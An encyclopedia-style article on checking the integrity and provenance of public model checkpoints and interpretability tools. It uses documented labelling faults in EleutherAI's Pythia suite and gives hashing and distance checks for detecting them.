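# Integrity and provenance of publicly released interpretability tools and model checkpoints

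## What is released, and what does it mean for a release to match its model?

Interpretability research studies the quantities a trained neural network computes between its input and its output, and what those quantities do. Many interpretability researchers never train a language model themselves. They download models that others have published, and often the tools for examining them as well. Whether their results are about the model they name therefore depends on the integrity and provenance of those files. A file has *integrity* if it is the one its publisher meant to release, unaltered and correctly labeled. Its *provenance* is its true history: who made it, and from which model, data, code and settings.

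The best documented case is Pythia, a suite of language models that the research group EleutherAI built for scientific study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained two models of each size, one on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a "deduplicated" copy with near-identical documents removed. Biderman and colleagues required such a suite to have "training provenance", which meant, among other things, that researchers can link every saved stage of a model to the exact text it had processed by then.

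Most of the faults found in these releases are honest mistakes. Deliberate tampering is a separate problem, though some of the same checks detect both.

### One study from download to result

A researcher wants to know what a single internal feature of a small language model does, and she chooses Pythia-70M-deduped. She and her findings are fictional, but the files and services in this example are real.

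A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, about 70 million of them here. At each training *step*, the software runs the model on a batch of text, measures how far off its predictions were, and shifts the weights slightly. One Pythia step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and a full run has 143,000 steps. A *checkpoint* is the saved weights at one step, and a *checkpoint series* is all the checkpoints a publisher releases from one run. EleutherAI released 154 per model: one from before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step.

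The checkpoints are on the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the site's *repositories* as version-controlled folders based on Git, the standard software for tracking changes to files. Each saved change is a *commit*. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so the identifier cannot later refer to something else. A *branch* is a name that points to a commit, and the repository's owner can later point it to a different one. A *revision* is a version of the repository, which a user can request by branch or by commit. EleutherAI gives each checkpoint its own branch, so the researcher requests "step143000" to get the checkpoint from the end of training. If she did not specify a revision, she would get the branch "main", which corresponds exactly to step143000 according to the model card (the description page) of EleutherAI's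 *Pythia-70M*.

The weights come with a *configuration* and a *tokenizer*. The configuration is a small file, `config.json`, that lists facts such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that its Transformers library first builds a model to that description with random weights, then loads the stored weights into it. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each token a number. The weights work properly only with the numbering used in training.

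Weights commonly come in two formats. Files ending in `.bin` normally use pickle, Python's general method for saving objects, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that opening a pickle file can run arbitrary code. The newer format, safetensors, holds a short text header followed by raw numbers and contains nothing executable, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. Transformers loads the safetensors file whenever there is one, but that file may not be the publisher's original. The commit history of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023) shows that an account named hails uploaded the `.bin` weights in April 2023, and an automated account called SFconvertbot submitted the safetensors version two months later. Safetensors files can also contain unchecked values. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a security firm's review of the safetensors library, found that the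 library did not check for exceptional values.

Hashes help to tell such copies apart. A *file hash* is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file, so changing any byte changes the hash. A *tensor hash* covers only the weight values and their names, shapes and number types, so repackaging the same weights leaves it unchanged. Pythia Paths, an unsigned online guide to the suite, reports that on "main" and "step143000" of Pythia-70M-deduped, the researcher's own model, the `.bin` files have the same file hash but the safetensors files do not. A later conversion could cause this difference even if the weights are identical. Comparing tensor hashes would show whether they are.

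She now loads the checkpoint through TransformerLens, a *wrapper library*, which is software that loads a model through its own interface so that researchers can read and change the model's internal computations. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular input. In Pythia-70M, each token position has a running list of 512 numbers, the *residual stream*, and each of the model's six layers reads from this list and adds to it. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the list into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A *lens* makes a similar conversion partway through the model to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The simplest lens reuses the model's unembedding, while others need a trained map, which their makers publish as a separate file.

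A *hook point* is the place in the model where the researcher reads or changes activations. Hers is `blocks.1.hook_resid_post`, the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at zero). TransformerLens can load a checkpoint by branch, tag or commit. It also accepts a step number alone, which it turns into a branch name by adding "step" in front, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* documents. Loading by step number is convenient, but it relies on a branch, which can later point to a different commit.

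Next comes a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. If x is the list of 512 numbers at the hook point, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and each f(x) gives the strength of one feature on this input. Here M is 32,768, and for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. The researcher did not train this SAE. It sits in a Hub repository, ctigges' *pythia-70m-deduped__res-sm_processed*, where the folder for layer 0 holds a configuration of 541 bytes, a weight file of 134 megabytes and a small file of sparsity statistics. The size is what one would expect: two matrices of 512 by 32,768 numbers, at four bytes each, come to 134 megabytes.

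She loads the SAE with a library called SAELens. Its *Usage Guide* recommends loading the model without the processing that the older TransformerLens interface applies by default, because most SAEs were trained on raw activations and the processing "may break your SAE". She follows the advice, then looks up feature 28500 on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini has labelled it "HTML table structures and their elements". She runs Pythia on the source code of some web pages, sets the feature to zero, and finds that the model gets worse at predicting table tags. Her paper reports that feature 28500 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M-deduped represents HTML tables.

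### Who controls the parts

That one sentence in her paper rests on files and services from several parties.

| File or service | Part in the study | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository: weights, `config.json`, tokenizer files | The model under study | EleutherAI |
| The Hub | Stores and delivers both sets of weights | Hugging Face |
| Transformers | Builds the model and loads the weights | Hugging Face |
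| TransformerLens | Gives access to activations | Its open-source maintainers |
| SAE repository: `cfg.json`, `sae_weights.safetensors`, `sparsity.safetensors` | Defines the 32,768 features | The account ctigges |
| SAELens | Finds, downloads and runs the SAE | Decode, an organization |
| Neuronpedia | Displays the feature and its label | Decode |
| gpt-4o-mini | Wrote the label | OpenAI |
| The study's own script | Picks names, revisions and the hook point | The researcher |

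Some of these parties are very small. Jonah Larson has been the primary maintainer of TransformerLens since February 2026 (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Neuronpedia describes itself and SAELens as the same organization, although they look like two independent projects.

No one listed in the table vouches for the combination, and the records an outsider would need to reconstruct it are incomplete. The feature's page on Neuronpedia gives the model's name, the hook point and the dataset behind the SAE, but no training step, branch or commit for the model. Neuronpedia's release page, *Sparse Autoencoders for Pythia-70M-Deduped*, credits the SAEs to "Under Peer Review" and links to an anonymous code archive. A second repository, Neuronpedia's *pythia-70m-deduped__res-sm*, holds SAE files in pickle format under nearly the same name. A user would have to check whether the two sets contain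 the same numbers.

If the makers of a dataset do not record which revision of a model generated it, that information can be lost permanently. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) relies on a benchmark archive with this gap. The paper supplies a recipe that pins every model to a specific commit, but the recipe cannot recover the revision that generated the archive's data.

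### Four claims that people run together

When someone calls a download "verified" or "the right one", they may be making any of four claims, each of which can be false even when the ones before it are true.

The weakest sense in which a release can match its model is that the download is uncorrupted, meaning that the bytes on the researcher's disk equal the bytes on the host. Suppose a faulty memory chip flips one bit as her computer saves Pythia-70M's weights, which are 16-bit numbers. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.02 into about 1,311, while flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than a thousandth of its value, which she will never notice. A file hash catches either error if she has the host's hash to compare it with.

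The file must also be the one the publisher meant to release. Suppose a publisher's upload script works through the 154 checkpoints in order, but a typing error makes it read from the same folder every time. The branch "step3000" then holds the weights from step 143,000. When the researcher uses that branch to study early training, her HTML feature appears fully formed after 2% of the run. Her file's hash matches the host's because the host has the same wrong file. A digital signature would also match, since the publisher would have unknowingly signed the wrong file.

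Third, the documented history may be false. Suppose a training run crashes at step 90,000 and the engineers restart it with a different random seed, which reshuffles the remaining text. They upload the intended checkpoints under the right labels but forget to mention the restart. The files have integrity, and most studies would be unaffected. But anyone who uses the published data order to work out what the model had read by step 100,000 will get a wrong answer. Both this kind of failure and the mislabelled upload are plausible. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports duplicated checkpoints, and evidence of a wrongly documented training set, among the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models.

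The last claim is that the tool describes the model well. Suppose the researcher types "pythia-70m" where she meant "pythia-70m-deduped". Both models and the SAE are intact, correctly labelled and honestly documented, but the SAE was trained on the deduplicated one. Separate training runs can produce very different weights even when the design is identical. For the first release of the 2.8-billion-parameter pair, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* gives a cosine similarity of 0.43 between the final weights of the standard and deduplicated models, where 1 would mean that the two sets of weights point in the same direction. Direction 28500 may or may not still pick out something related to HTML in the wrong model, and the label on Neuronpedia is no evidence either way. An SAE can also describe its own model badly, for instance because it has too few features or because the label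 is a poor guess. Those weaknesses of the method would remain even if every file were in order. Only failures caused by a mismatch are a matter of integrity or provenance.

An attacker could deliberately cause any of these failures. Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security weaknesses, has a rule, *B615*, that flags every Hub download that does not name a commit, because someone with control of a repository could put malicious files behind an existing branch or tag. An owner who corrects a mistake in good faith also changes what the branch points to. Naming the commit protects researchers from both kinds of change, but does not correct a file that was already wrong in that commit.

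### Why nothing breaks

Some mismatches cause an immediate error. For example, an SAE for Pythia-160M takes 768 numbers per token, so the matrix multiplication fails when it is given the 512 from Pythia-70M. Loading software can check that the stored arrays have the names and shapes the configuration specifies, but it cannot check that they contain the right values.

Names and shapes are nearly useless as a safeguard against loading the wrong Pythia weights. All 154 checkpoints of a model have the same architecture, and so do the standard and deduplicated versions. This uniformity is good for controlled comparison, but it also means that any of the 308 sets of weights at a given size can load in place of any other. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a study of how Pythia models develop during training, detected a corrupted series because its protocol required every checkpoint to have a distinct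 hash before use.

An SAE will run on any activations of the right shape, according to the SAELens documentation. The quick-start code there passes random numbers to an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model, then computes features and a reconstruction from them. The residual stream of Pythia-70M is 512 numbers wide after every layer, so an SAE for layer 1 will also run on layer 4. A large reconstruction error would be a warning sign, if the researcher looks at it. It is easier to miss with a common SAELens setting that adds the error back to the SAE's output, which restores the original activation exactly. The model's predictions then stay normal however bad the SAE is, until somebody alters a feature.

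A wrong checkpoint also produces plausible output, because it is usually a working model. Benchmark scores may not expose the error. Biderman and colleagues found that deduplicating the training data did not clearly improve language modelling performance, so a swap between the two versions could easily pass for ordinary variation. A researcher could detect an early checkpoint substituted for a late one, but only by running the benchmark and knowing what score to expect.

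A mismatch can produce results that look like discoveries. If every branch in a checkpoint series held the same weights, a graph of any property against training time would be flat, and a researcher could reasonably report that the model learns the property early and keeps it.

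## What defects have been found in public checkpoint series?

EleutherAI built Pythia for controlled studies of training, giving models of every size the same data in the same order. Researchers can attribute differences between checkpoints of one model to training, and differences between models at the same step to size, but only if the checkpoints are labeled correctly. Interpretability researchers use these comparisons to find out when a feature or circuit forms and whether it forms sooner in larger models.

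Several labels were wrong, some of them for years, and none of the researchers who found the faults reported signs of tampering. These cases all concern Pythia, but other public series, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, may have similar faults.

### Five releases of the 2.8B model

The worst faults are in the standard Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. W. Li found them in early 2026 while preparing to retrain the deduplicated version, which had to start from a trustworthy copy of the untrained weights. EleutherAI had published both models five times under different names, and Li compared all five releases in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*.

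| Generation | Repository of the standard model | State of the standard model | State of the deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pythia-2.7b` | No fault noticed | No fault noticed |
| 2 | `pythia-2.8b-v0` | Identical to generation 1 | Identical to generation 1 |
| 3 | `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b` | Every label holds the final checkpoint of generations 1 and 2 | Every label holds the final checkpoint of generations 1 and 2 |
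| 4 | `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1` | Every label holds the same weights, which nearly match the final deduplicated checkpoint | No fault noticed |
| 5 | `pythia-2.8b` | Single-file weights: same fault as generation 4. Split files: each label holds the deduplicated model's weights for that step | No fault noticed |

The "2.7b" in the oldest name refers to the same model size, with the parameters counted differently. The `neox-ckpt` repositories hold weights in the format of GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training software.

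Generation 5 has the name most people would look for, and its faults are the most confusing. A large model's weights can be stored in one file or split into several, called shards, and this repository had both. Under the label "step3000", the single files held weights from the end of training, while the shards held step-3000 weights from a different model. Which wrong weights a user got therefore depended on which file the loading software picked.

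Neither place had a separate standard model. Li measured a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the repeated weights and the final deduplicated checkpoint. The standard and deduplicated models of the first release, which are separate runs, are far less similar. The repeated weights therefore almost certainly come from the deduplicated run, although Li does not explain why the match is imperfect. Anyone who used these files to measure the effect of deduplication at this size compared a model with itself, or with a near copy, and would have found no effect even if one existed.

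Li's audit groups generation 3 with generations 4 and 5 as products of one training setup, but also reports that the files in generation 3 are copies of the final checkpoint from the earlier setup. These statements appear to conflict, though the grouping may refer to what EleutherAI meant to upload. Li's retraining also suggests that EleutherAI trained the later deduplicated model on the standard Pile by mistake, which would mean that the only intact series in the last three generations is mislabeled.

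The file list of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* shows that the problem could have lasted more than two years. Its main branch held a `.bin` file and a safetensors file, both that old and 5.68 gigabytes each. The commit *Adding safetensors variant of this model* credits the safetensors file to the Hub's conversion bot. If the bot converts a file with wrong weights, the new file will have the same wrong weights, so agreement between the two formats is poor evidence that either is right.

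### How the other reports compare

Xun found the fault in the same repository with a hash check, but describes it a little differently from Li. Xun writes that the safetensors and `.bin` files are "byte-for-byte clones of one another", which cannot be literally true because the two formats arrange their bytes differently. Xun probably means that each format repeats one file across the labels, as Li reports. Xun also describes the shards as having identical content under different labels. According to Li, the shards do change from step to step, but each is a copy of the matching file in the deduplicated repository, so a search for repeats within the standard repository would not find them.

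A third report is issue 195 on Pythia's GitHub page, which Xun cites with the date 6 March 2026. According to its title, the checkpoints are the same from step 0 to step 6300. Pythia has no checkpoint at step 6,300, so the number is probably a mistake, perhaps for 63,000. Either number is consistent with Li's finding that the single files were the same under every label, since a user who had compared only some of the labels would naturally report a range.

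Xun's own results appear unaffected by the repeated file. The study quarantined the bad series and took its 2.8B measurements from a revision that had passed the check. The 2.8B model's scores also change between checkpoints, which would not happen if the weights were identical. On a measure of how well the model's output separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, it rises from 0.534 at step 1,000 to 0.857 at step 64,000 and 0.968 at the end. This rise does not rule out the possibility that the checkpoints are same-step copies of the deduplicated model, which would improve with training in much the same way.

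Xun's main conclusion would stand even without the 2.8B model. Xun tested whether pushing a model's activations along a direction that a simple classifier can read changes the model's answers, and found no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Dropping the eight combinations for 2.8B leaves 37 of 40. Dropping them would do more to weaken Xun's secondary finding that the push is sometimes harmful early in training, because two of the four combinations supporting it are from the 2.8B model.

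### What EleutherAI has repaired

Li added a postscript saying that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files. The repair was still incomplete in October 2026, when Oh, Ahn and Yu described two remaining faults in the 2.8B repository in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026). They were studying how the two halves of each unit in a network's feed-forward layers come to match during training, using seven sizes of Pythia and their own models. For each label, they recorded the commit and checked that no other label in the repository had a file with the same hash.

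All eleven labels from "step54000" to "step64000" held the weights of step 143,000 in both formats. Also, 77 of the 154 labels shared one outdated single-file safetensors copy. Oh and colleagues used step 65,000 in place of step 64,000, read step 32,000 from its `.bin` file, and reported both faults to the maintainers.

Comparing this with Li's audit shows that somebody replaced files in between. In February the shards for step 64,000 matched the deduplicated model at step 64,000, so they must have differed from those for step 143,000. By October the files under the two labels were identical in both formats. EleutherAI probably uploaded new weights, made a new mistake with eleven labels, and left an old file on 77. Neither Li nor Oh and colleagues give a date for a completed repair.

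Because of the leftover file, software that defaults to a single safetensors file would still load the old weights from half the labels, even where the `.bin` file next to it is correct.

The eleven labels could also mislead someone trying to replicate a known result. EleutherAI's original study found that a model's accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions starts to correlate with how often the relevant terms appear in its training data. According to Pythia Paths, this correlation appears around step 65,000, mainly in models of 2.8B parameters or more. In the repository as Oh and colleagues found it, the 2.8B model would seem to acquire the correlation at step 54,000, keep it for eleven checkpoints, and perhaps lose it at step 65,000. A researcher who tested only steps 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000 would miss this pattern, and the model would appear to have finished learning by step 64,000.

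Oh and colleagues moved one measurement by 1,000 steps, which is unlikely to have affected their results, and their central experiments use models they trained themselves. But they read the shards wherever a label had them, and their check, which compared labels within one repository, could not reveal shards copied from another. If EleutherAI had not replaced all the shards that Li found to be copies, some readings for the standard model describe the deduplicated model.

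### Which uses of the 2.8B files are affected

How many published studies used the bad files is unknown, but what each can still claim depends on what it measured.

A paper that used only the final checkpoint of the standard model studied a working language model of the stated size. Its findings about that model hold, but the training data it names may be wrong. The defect matters more for a paper that followed the model through training. If its software loaded the single files, it measured the same weights repeatedly, and its 2.8B results can't show how the model developed. If the software loaded the shards, the results describe real training, but of the deduplicated model. A flat graph of results over training would suggest that the software loaded the single files.

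This reasoning partly protects the original finding about term frequency, because a correlation that appears partway through training cannot come from a series of identical checkpoints. The correlation could still come from checkpoints copied from the same steps of the deduplicated model. That would affect the claim about the training data but not the claim that the correlation emerges late.

Some studies avoided the problem because they used only smaller models. *Basic facts about language models during training*, an early analysis of Pythia's weights, stops at the model then called 1.3B. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) uses seven sizes from 14M to 1.4B. The choice of sizes does not show that either group of researchers knew of the fault.

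### A stray checkpoint in the 1B series

Wang and colleagues found a different fault while testing whether recent changes in a model's weights predict the next ones, a method that is very sensitive to a checkpoint that does not belong. In the 1B series, the weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 were close to each other, as they should be in a continuous run, but the weights in the checkpoint labelled "step116000" were not close to either. It was also the only 1B checkpoint that EleutherAI had exported by a different process. Wang and colleagues conclude that it comes from another training run and has been wrong since EleutherAI first uploaded it.

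A thread on the Hub suggests how this could have happened. The thread, *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, begins with a complaint from yumpus and lists ten missing checkpoints of the 12B model and one of the 1B model, at step 116,000. The maintainer, hails, replied that the 12B files were now in place and that the 1B file would follow. A file prepared separately, long after the rest, could easily have been mixed up.

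More than one set of 1B weights existed, so a mix-up was possible. According to a copy of EleutherAI's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, EleutherAI trained the 1B model in a different 16-bit number format from the others because the model had an irrecoverable loss spike late in training in the usual format. Wang and colleagues also found that the public training log for the released model joins three successive runs, each resuming where the previous one stopped. The logs agree almost perfectly where they overlap, so the restarts seem to have done no harm. The run that produced the stray checkpoint remains unidentified.

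How much a faulty checkpoint affects a study depends on the study's method. On a graph of test scores, one wrong checkpoint out of 154 would be one odd point, if it was visible at all. Wang and colleagues compare a stretch of past changes with the change over the next five checkpoints, so the same checkpoint distorts up to seven of their 123 measurement points. They removed the affected values and left the 1B model out of all comparisons between sizes. Their main results come from the 70M, 160M and 410M models, which the fault does not affect.

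Public reports of missing checkpoints are common. Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists complaints about gaps in the 6.9B and 12B series, and one about a "possible error" at step 32,000 of the deduplicated 12B model. A missing file does little scientific harm because the researcher sees the download fail, but a wrong file in its place does more.

The same list includes a report that the checkpoints for step 0 and step 1 are identical in all Pythia models. This need not be a fault, because training began with a warm-up, during which the learning rate (the size of each update) rises gradually. If the rate starts at exactly zero, the first update changes nothing and the two checkpoints should be identical. Researchers who check that every file in a series is unique will have to allow for this.

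### Two small models trained on the wrong data

EleutherAI added two smaller models, *Pythia-14M* and *Pythia-31M*, after releasing the original suite, because interpretability researchers had asked for them. Until 27 February 2026, the models under both names were the wrong ones, trained on the deduplicated Pile instead of the standard Pile. EleutherAI moved them to new repositories with "deduped" in the name and replaced them with models trained on the standard Pile. The model cards for both models now include an explanation and an apology.

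The name of these checkpoints implied the wrong training data, although they were in the right order and came from real, complete runs. Comparing hashes within the series could not have revealed the error.

The mistake affected PolyPythias, a study of how much a model depends on the random choices made at the start of training. For each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M, EleutherAI trained nine more models with new random seeds, which set both the initial weights and the order of the data. The study compared these models with the original, which it treated as "seed 0". At 14M and 31M, the original was the deduplicated model.

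Pythia Paths traced this mismatch through the published evaluation files. The files for seed 0 at 14M and 31M list commits that now belong to the deduplicated repositories, while seeds 1 to 9 used the standard Pile. EleutherAI's collection page, *PolyPythias*, shows the same mismatch. At 14M and 31M it lists the "deduped" models beside the nine standard ones, but at the other three sizes it lists the standard original.

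At two of the five sizes, one run in ten differs in its data as well as its seed. The deduplicated Pile has about 207 billion tokens and each model trained on about 300 billion, so the seed-0 models saw roughly half of their text twice. The models trained on the standard Pile did not complete one full pass.

Most of the study's conclusions should still hold. The comparisons among seeds 1 to 9 are sound at every size, and so is everything at 70M, 160M and 410M, including the study's most striking exception, two 410M runs whose training loss spiked and whose development then diverged from the rest. An accidental change of data would tend to make runs look less alike, so it is unlikely to explain the general finding that different seeds lead to similar results. Estimates of how far seed 0 differs from the others at 14M and 31M are not reliable, and getting reliable ones would require repeating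 the comparison with the corrected models.

The card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* states that, throughout the set, a name without a seed number means the original model. A reader who follows that rule today to repeat the published comparison gets a 14M model that was not in the study. Earlier papers that give only the name "pythia-14m" are ambiguous unless they also give a download date or a commit. The card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* is also out of date, since it still states that the model has no standard counterpart.

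### Labels that hide differences in training

Some Pythia labels point to the intended weights but can mislead users about how many updates a model has had. The main example is the original release of the suite, now called v0. EleutherAI trained three of its sizes, 160M, 410M and 1.4B, with batches of about 4 million tokens, and the rest with batches of about 2 million. The three sizes therefore reached the same total of 300 billion tokens in 71,500 steps instead of 143,000. EleutherAI doubled the step numbers in their labels so that the same label would mark the same amount of training text in every size. As Pythia Paths explains, "step1000" in those three series is the model after 500 updates.

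The doubled labels are right for comparing models that have read the same amount of text, but not for questions about the number of updates, such as how long a structure takes to form after the learning rate peaks. *Basic facts about language models during training* covers v0 models in this size range and reports that their weights shift rapidly from a bell-shaped distribution to one with many extreme values. The shift does not depend on the labels, but if it happens at the same label in a 410M and a 1B model, the smaller model reached it in half as many updates.

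The v0 release had another inconsistency that is not visible in the labels. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of training in models up to 2.8B, but to zero in the 6.9B and 12B models. EleutherAI later retrained the suite with one batch size and one learning-rate rule, and reports that this did not affect benchmark performance. That is reassuring about overall ability, but benchmarks might not detect changes in the internal structures that interpretability researchers study.

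In the retrained Pythia suite, the training configurations for the 6.9B and 12B models left out a setting for the initial random weights, so the software used a different initialization method from the one it used for the smaller models. A user reported this in issue 135 on Pythia's GitHub page. The checkpoints at those sizes are the ones EleutherAI trained, and the inconsistency doesn't affect studies of one model over time. But any difference between the two largest models and the others could come from size, initialization, or both.

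In Xun's results, for example, the noise floor (the typical effect of pushing activations in a random direction) more than doubles between the 2.8B and 6.9B models and rises only slightly at 12B. Size may well explain the jump, since the noise floor also rises steadily among the smaller models. This can't be confirmed with the Pythia suite, because it has no 6.9B model initialized the same way as the small ones. The term-frequency result is less affected by this problem, because the correlation already appears at 2.8B, and that model was initialized the same way as the smaller ones.

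## How can a reader check that a checkpoint is the one its label names?

Anyone can repeat the checks that revealed the faults in Pythia. Some take seconds and need no download, so it makes sense to run those first. Others need every file in a series, which for Wang and colleagues came to 24 gigabytes for the 70M model and 436 gigabytes for the 1.4B.

Before running any of these checks, a reader needs to know what the number in the label means. *Look Closer* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, warns that a file named `epoch146.pth` may not come from the 146th pass through the data. The number is a count of saves, which the training software made every 2,000 batches. In a run of 30 epochs with 151 saves, that file would come from around epoch 29. The doubled step numbers in Pythia v0 can mislead readers in the same way. Readers can confirm what a publisher meant by a number only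 from the documentation or the training code.

### Fix the version and the file

A branch such as "step3000" can change, so the reader should look up on the Hub which commit it points to, record that commit's identifier, and load the model by that identifier from then on. The branch "step116000" of EleutherAI's *pythia-1b*, which holds the stray checkpoint, has seven commits, and its weight file was added about a year after the first. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) keep a manifest that records the commit that "main" points to, checksums for the files, the tokenizer's revision and a hash of the configuration.

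A commit covers a whole repository, so it doesn't show which weight file the software loaded. In the 2.8B repository, the single files and the shards held different weights under the same label. The record should therefore include the name of the loaded file, and a script can specify which file to load instead of relying on the library's defaults.

It should also identify the weights that were in memory when the measurement ran. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) examines two reproductions in which values stored during training disagreed with values computed later from the saved model. The training script had stored its values using the final weights, then reloaded the best-scoring weights from earlier in the run. Computing both sets of values from the same weights removed 91% of the gap in one reproduction and 90% in the other. The final and best-scoring weights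 came from the same run, and no label was wrong.

### Hash the file

Git handles large files badly, so a Hub repository stores a three-line pointer in place of each one. The pointer contains the format version, the file's size and its SHA-256 hash, a standard 256-bit fingerprint. EleutherAI's pointer for the single safetensors file of Pythia-2.8B lists a size of 5,684,693,096 bytes and a hash that starts with "ab496f1c". The commit identifier depends on the pointer's contents, including the hash, so it identifies the exact bytes of the weights.

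Users can compute the hash of their own copy and compare it with this record. In October 2025, hanouticelina (2025) proposed a command, `hf cache verify`, that does this for one repository at a time. It checks every revision in the user's local cache unless the user names particular ones. For each revision, it lists the files on the Hub, looks for files missing from either the Hub or the cache, then computes and compares checksums. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the command exits with an error status if it finds a mismatch, so a script can stop before the experiment starts.

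Small files need a different check from large ones. *PDE-OBS* (2026), a benchmark for models of physical systems, checked its large files by SHA-256 and the rest by Git's identifiers. Git adds a short header before hashing a file, so a plain hash of `config.json` will not match the identifier Git shows, even if the file is intact.

The mislabelled Pythia checkpoints would all have passed these comparisons, which test only the download.

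### Hash the weights

A file hash changes whenever someone repackages the weights. Suppose one file stores tensor A and then tensor B, while another stores B and then A, with a note about the software that saved them. The numbers are identical, but the bytes are in a different order and the note adds more, so the file hashes differ. A tensor hash avoids this by reading the tensors in a fixed order and ignoring everything else in the file:

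```python
import hashlib, torch

def tensor_hash(tensors):              # dictionary: name -> tensor
    h = hashlib.sha256()
    for name in sorted(tensors):
        t = tensors[name].detach().cpu().contiguous()
        h.update(f"{name}|{tuple(t.shape)}|{t.dtype}|".encode())
        h.update(t.reshape(-1).view(torch.uint8).numpy().tobytes())
    return h.hexdigest()
```

Sorting the names removes the effect of storage order. The name, shape and number type come before the values because the same bytes could otherwise represent either a 2-by-6 matrix or a 3-by-4 one. If a model is split into shards, the user first collects the tensors from all of them into one dictionary.

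Publishers who repackage files can also record which new hash replaces each old one. Before releasing its models, the PDE-OBS team removed the optimizer state (extra numbers needed only to resume training) and identifying metadata. This changed the hash of every affected file but did not change any model parameters, and *PDE-OBS* supplies lists that map each original hash to the released one.

A tensor hash can still differ between two copies of the same model. Converting 16-bit weights to 32-bit preserves every value but changes the bytes. Libraries also name tensors differently, so *modelDNA* (2026), a method for tracing how models are related, first translates the names into common roles such as "attention query". Some files also contain arrays that training never changes. Pythia-2.8B's trained weights take up about 5.55 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the file is 5.68 gigabytes. The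 difference is almost exactly the size of 32 causal masks, one per layer. These fixed arrays stop a token from using later tokens.

It is better to keep a hash for each tensor as well as one for the whole model. In the checkpoint-reload study, conversion dropped 40 tensors used only in training and left the rest unchanged. A list of hashes would show this, while a single hash would show only that something had changed. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models, computes a digest for each layer and adds them in any order to get one for the model. Each layer's digest should also cover its name or position, because otherwise swapping two layers would leave the sum unchanged.

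### Compare the labels with each other

Checkpoints from different steps should have different weights. Before checkpoints could be used, Xun's written protocol required a hash of the weights in each of the study's 48 files (six model sizes at eight steps), a fixed revision for each series, and no matching hashes within a series. The faulty 2.8B series failed these checks before the study had produced any results from it. Xun then discarded the file lists that included the series, made new ones, and logged the incident in a record that allows additions but no edits.

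Xun recommends that every study of a checkpoint series hash its checkpoints and stop if any two match, because neither file size nor a successful load reveals the fault. This is good advice and takes little work, but hashing only the checkpoints a study uses can miss a repeated file. In October 2026, eleven labels from step 54,000 to step 64,000 held the final weights. Xun's check would have caught this fault too, because its eight steps include both 64,000 and the final step, 143,000. A study that used steps 32,000, 60,000 and 100,000 would have passed the check with the wrong file at 60,000.

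Comparing all 154 labels is therefore worthwhile, and a reader can do it using the file hashes in the Hub's pointers, without downloading about 875 gigabytes of weights (5.68 gigabytes per checkpoint). Equal file hashes are conclusive evidence that two labels point to the same weights. Different hashes are weaker evidence that the weights differ, since someone may have repackaged the same weights, so the reader should still compute tensor hashes for the checkpoints that the study will use.

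A gate also needs a short list of expected repeats, such as EleutherAI's "main" and "step143000", and possibly steps 0 and 1.

### Compare the labels with sister models

Xun's gate cannot detect a series copied step by step from another model, as the 2.8B shards were. To find such a copy, the reader has to compare its hashes with those of every other model of the same shape from the same publisher, including older releases and versions trained with other random seeds. In this case the Hub's records would probably have been enough, since *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes the shards as clones.

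A match at step 0 need not be a fault here either, because the original standard and deduplicated 2.8B models probably began from the same initial weights. At step 1,000 their cosine similarity was 0.993, much higher than one would expect from independent random starts.

### Measure the distance between neighbours

The stray checkpoint in the 1B series repeated no other checkpoint in its series, so Wang and colleagues needed to look at the weights themselves. To compare two checkpoints, write all the weights of each as one long list, a and b. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

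‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Cosine similarity compares only their directions:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two checkpoints' lists of weights is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Doubling every weight in one list leaves the cosine unchanged but changes the distance between the lists, so both are worth computing.

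During training, weights usually move a little between one saved checkpoint and the next. A checkpoint inserted from another run, like the stray one at step 116,000, is far from both its neighbours, while the neighbours are close to each other. A simple way to put a number on it, for a checkpoint b between neighbours a and c, is

r = (‖a − b‖ + ‖b − c‖) / ‖a − c‖

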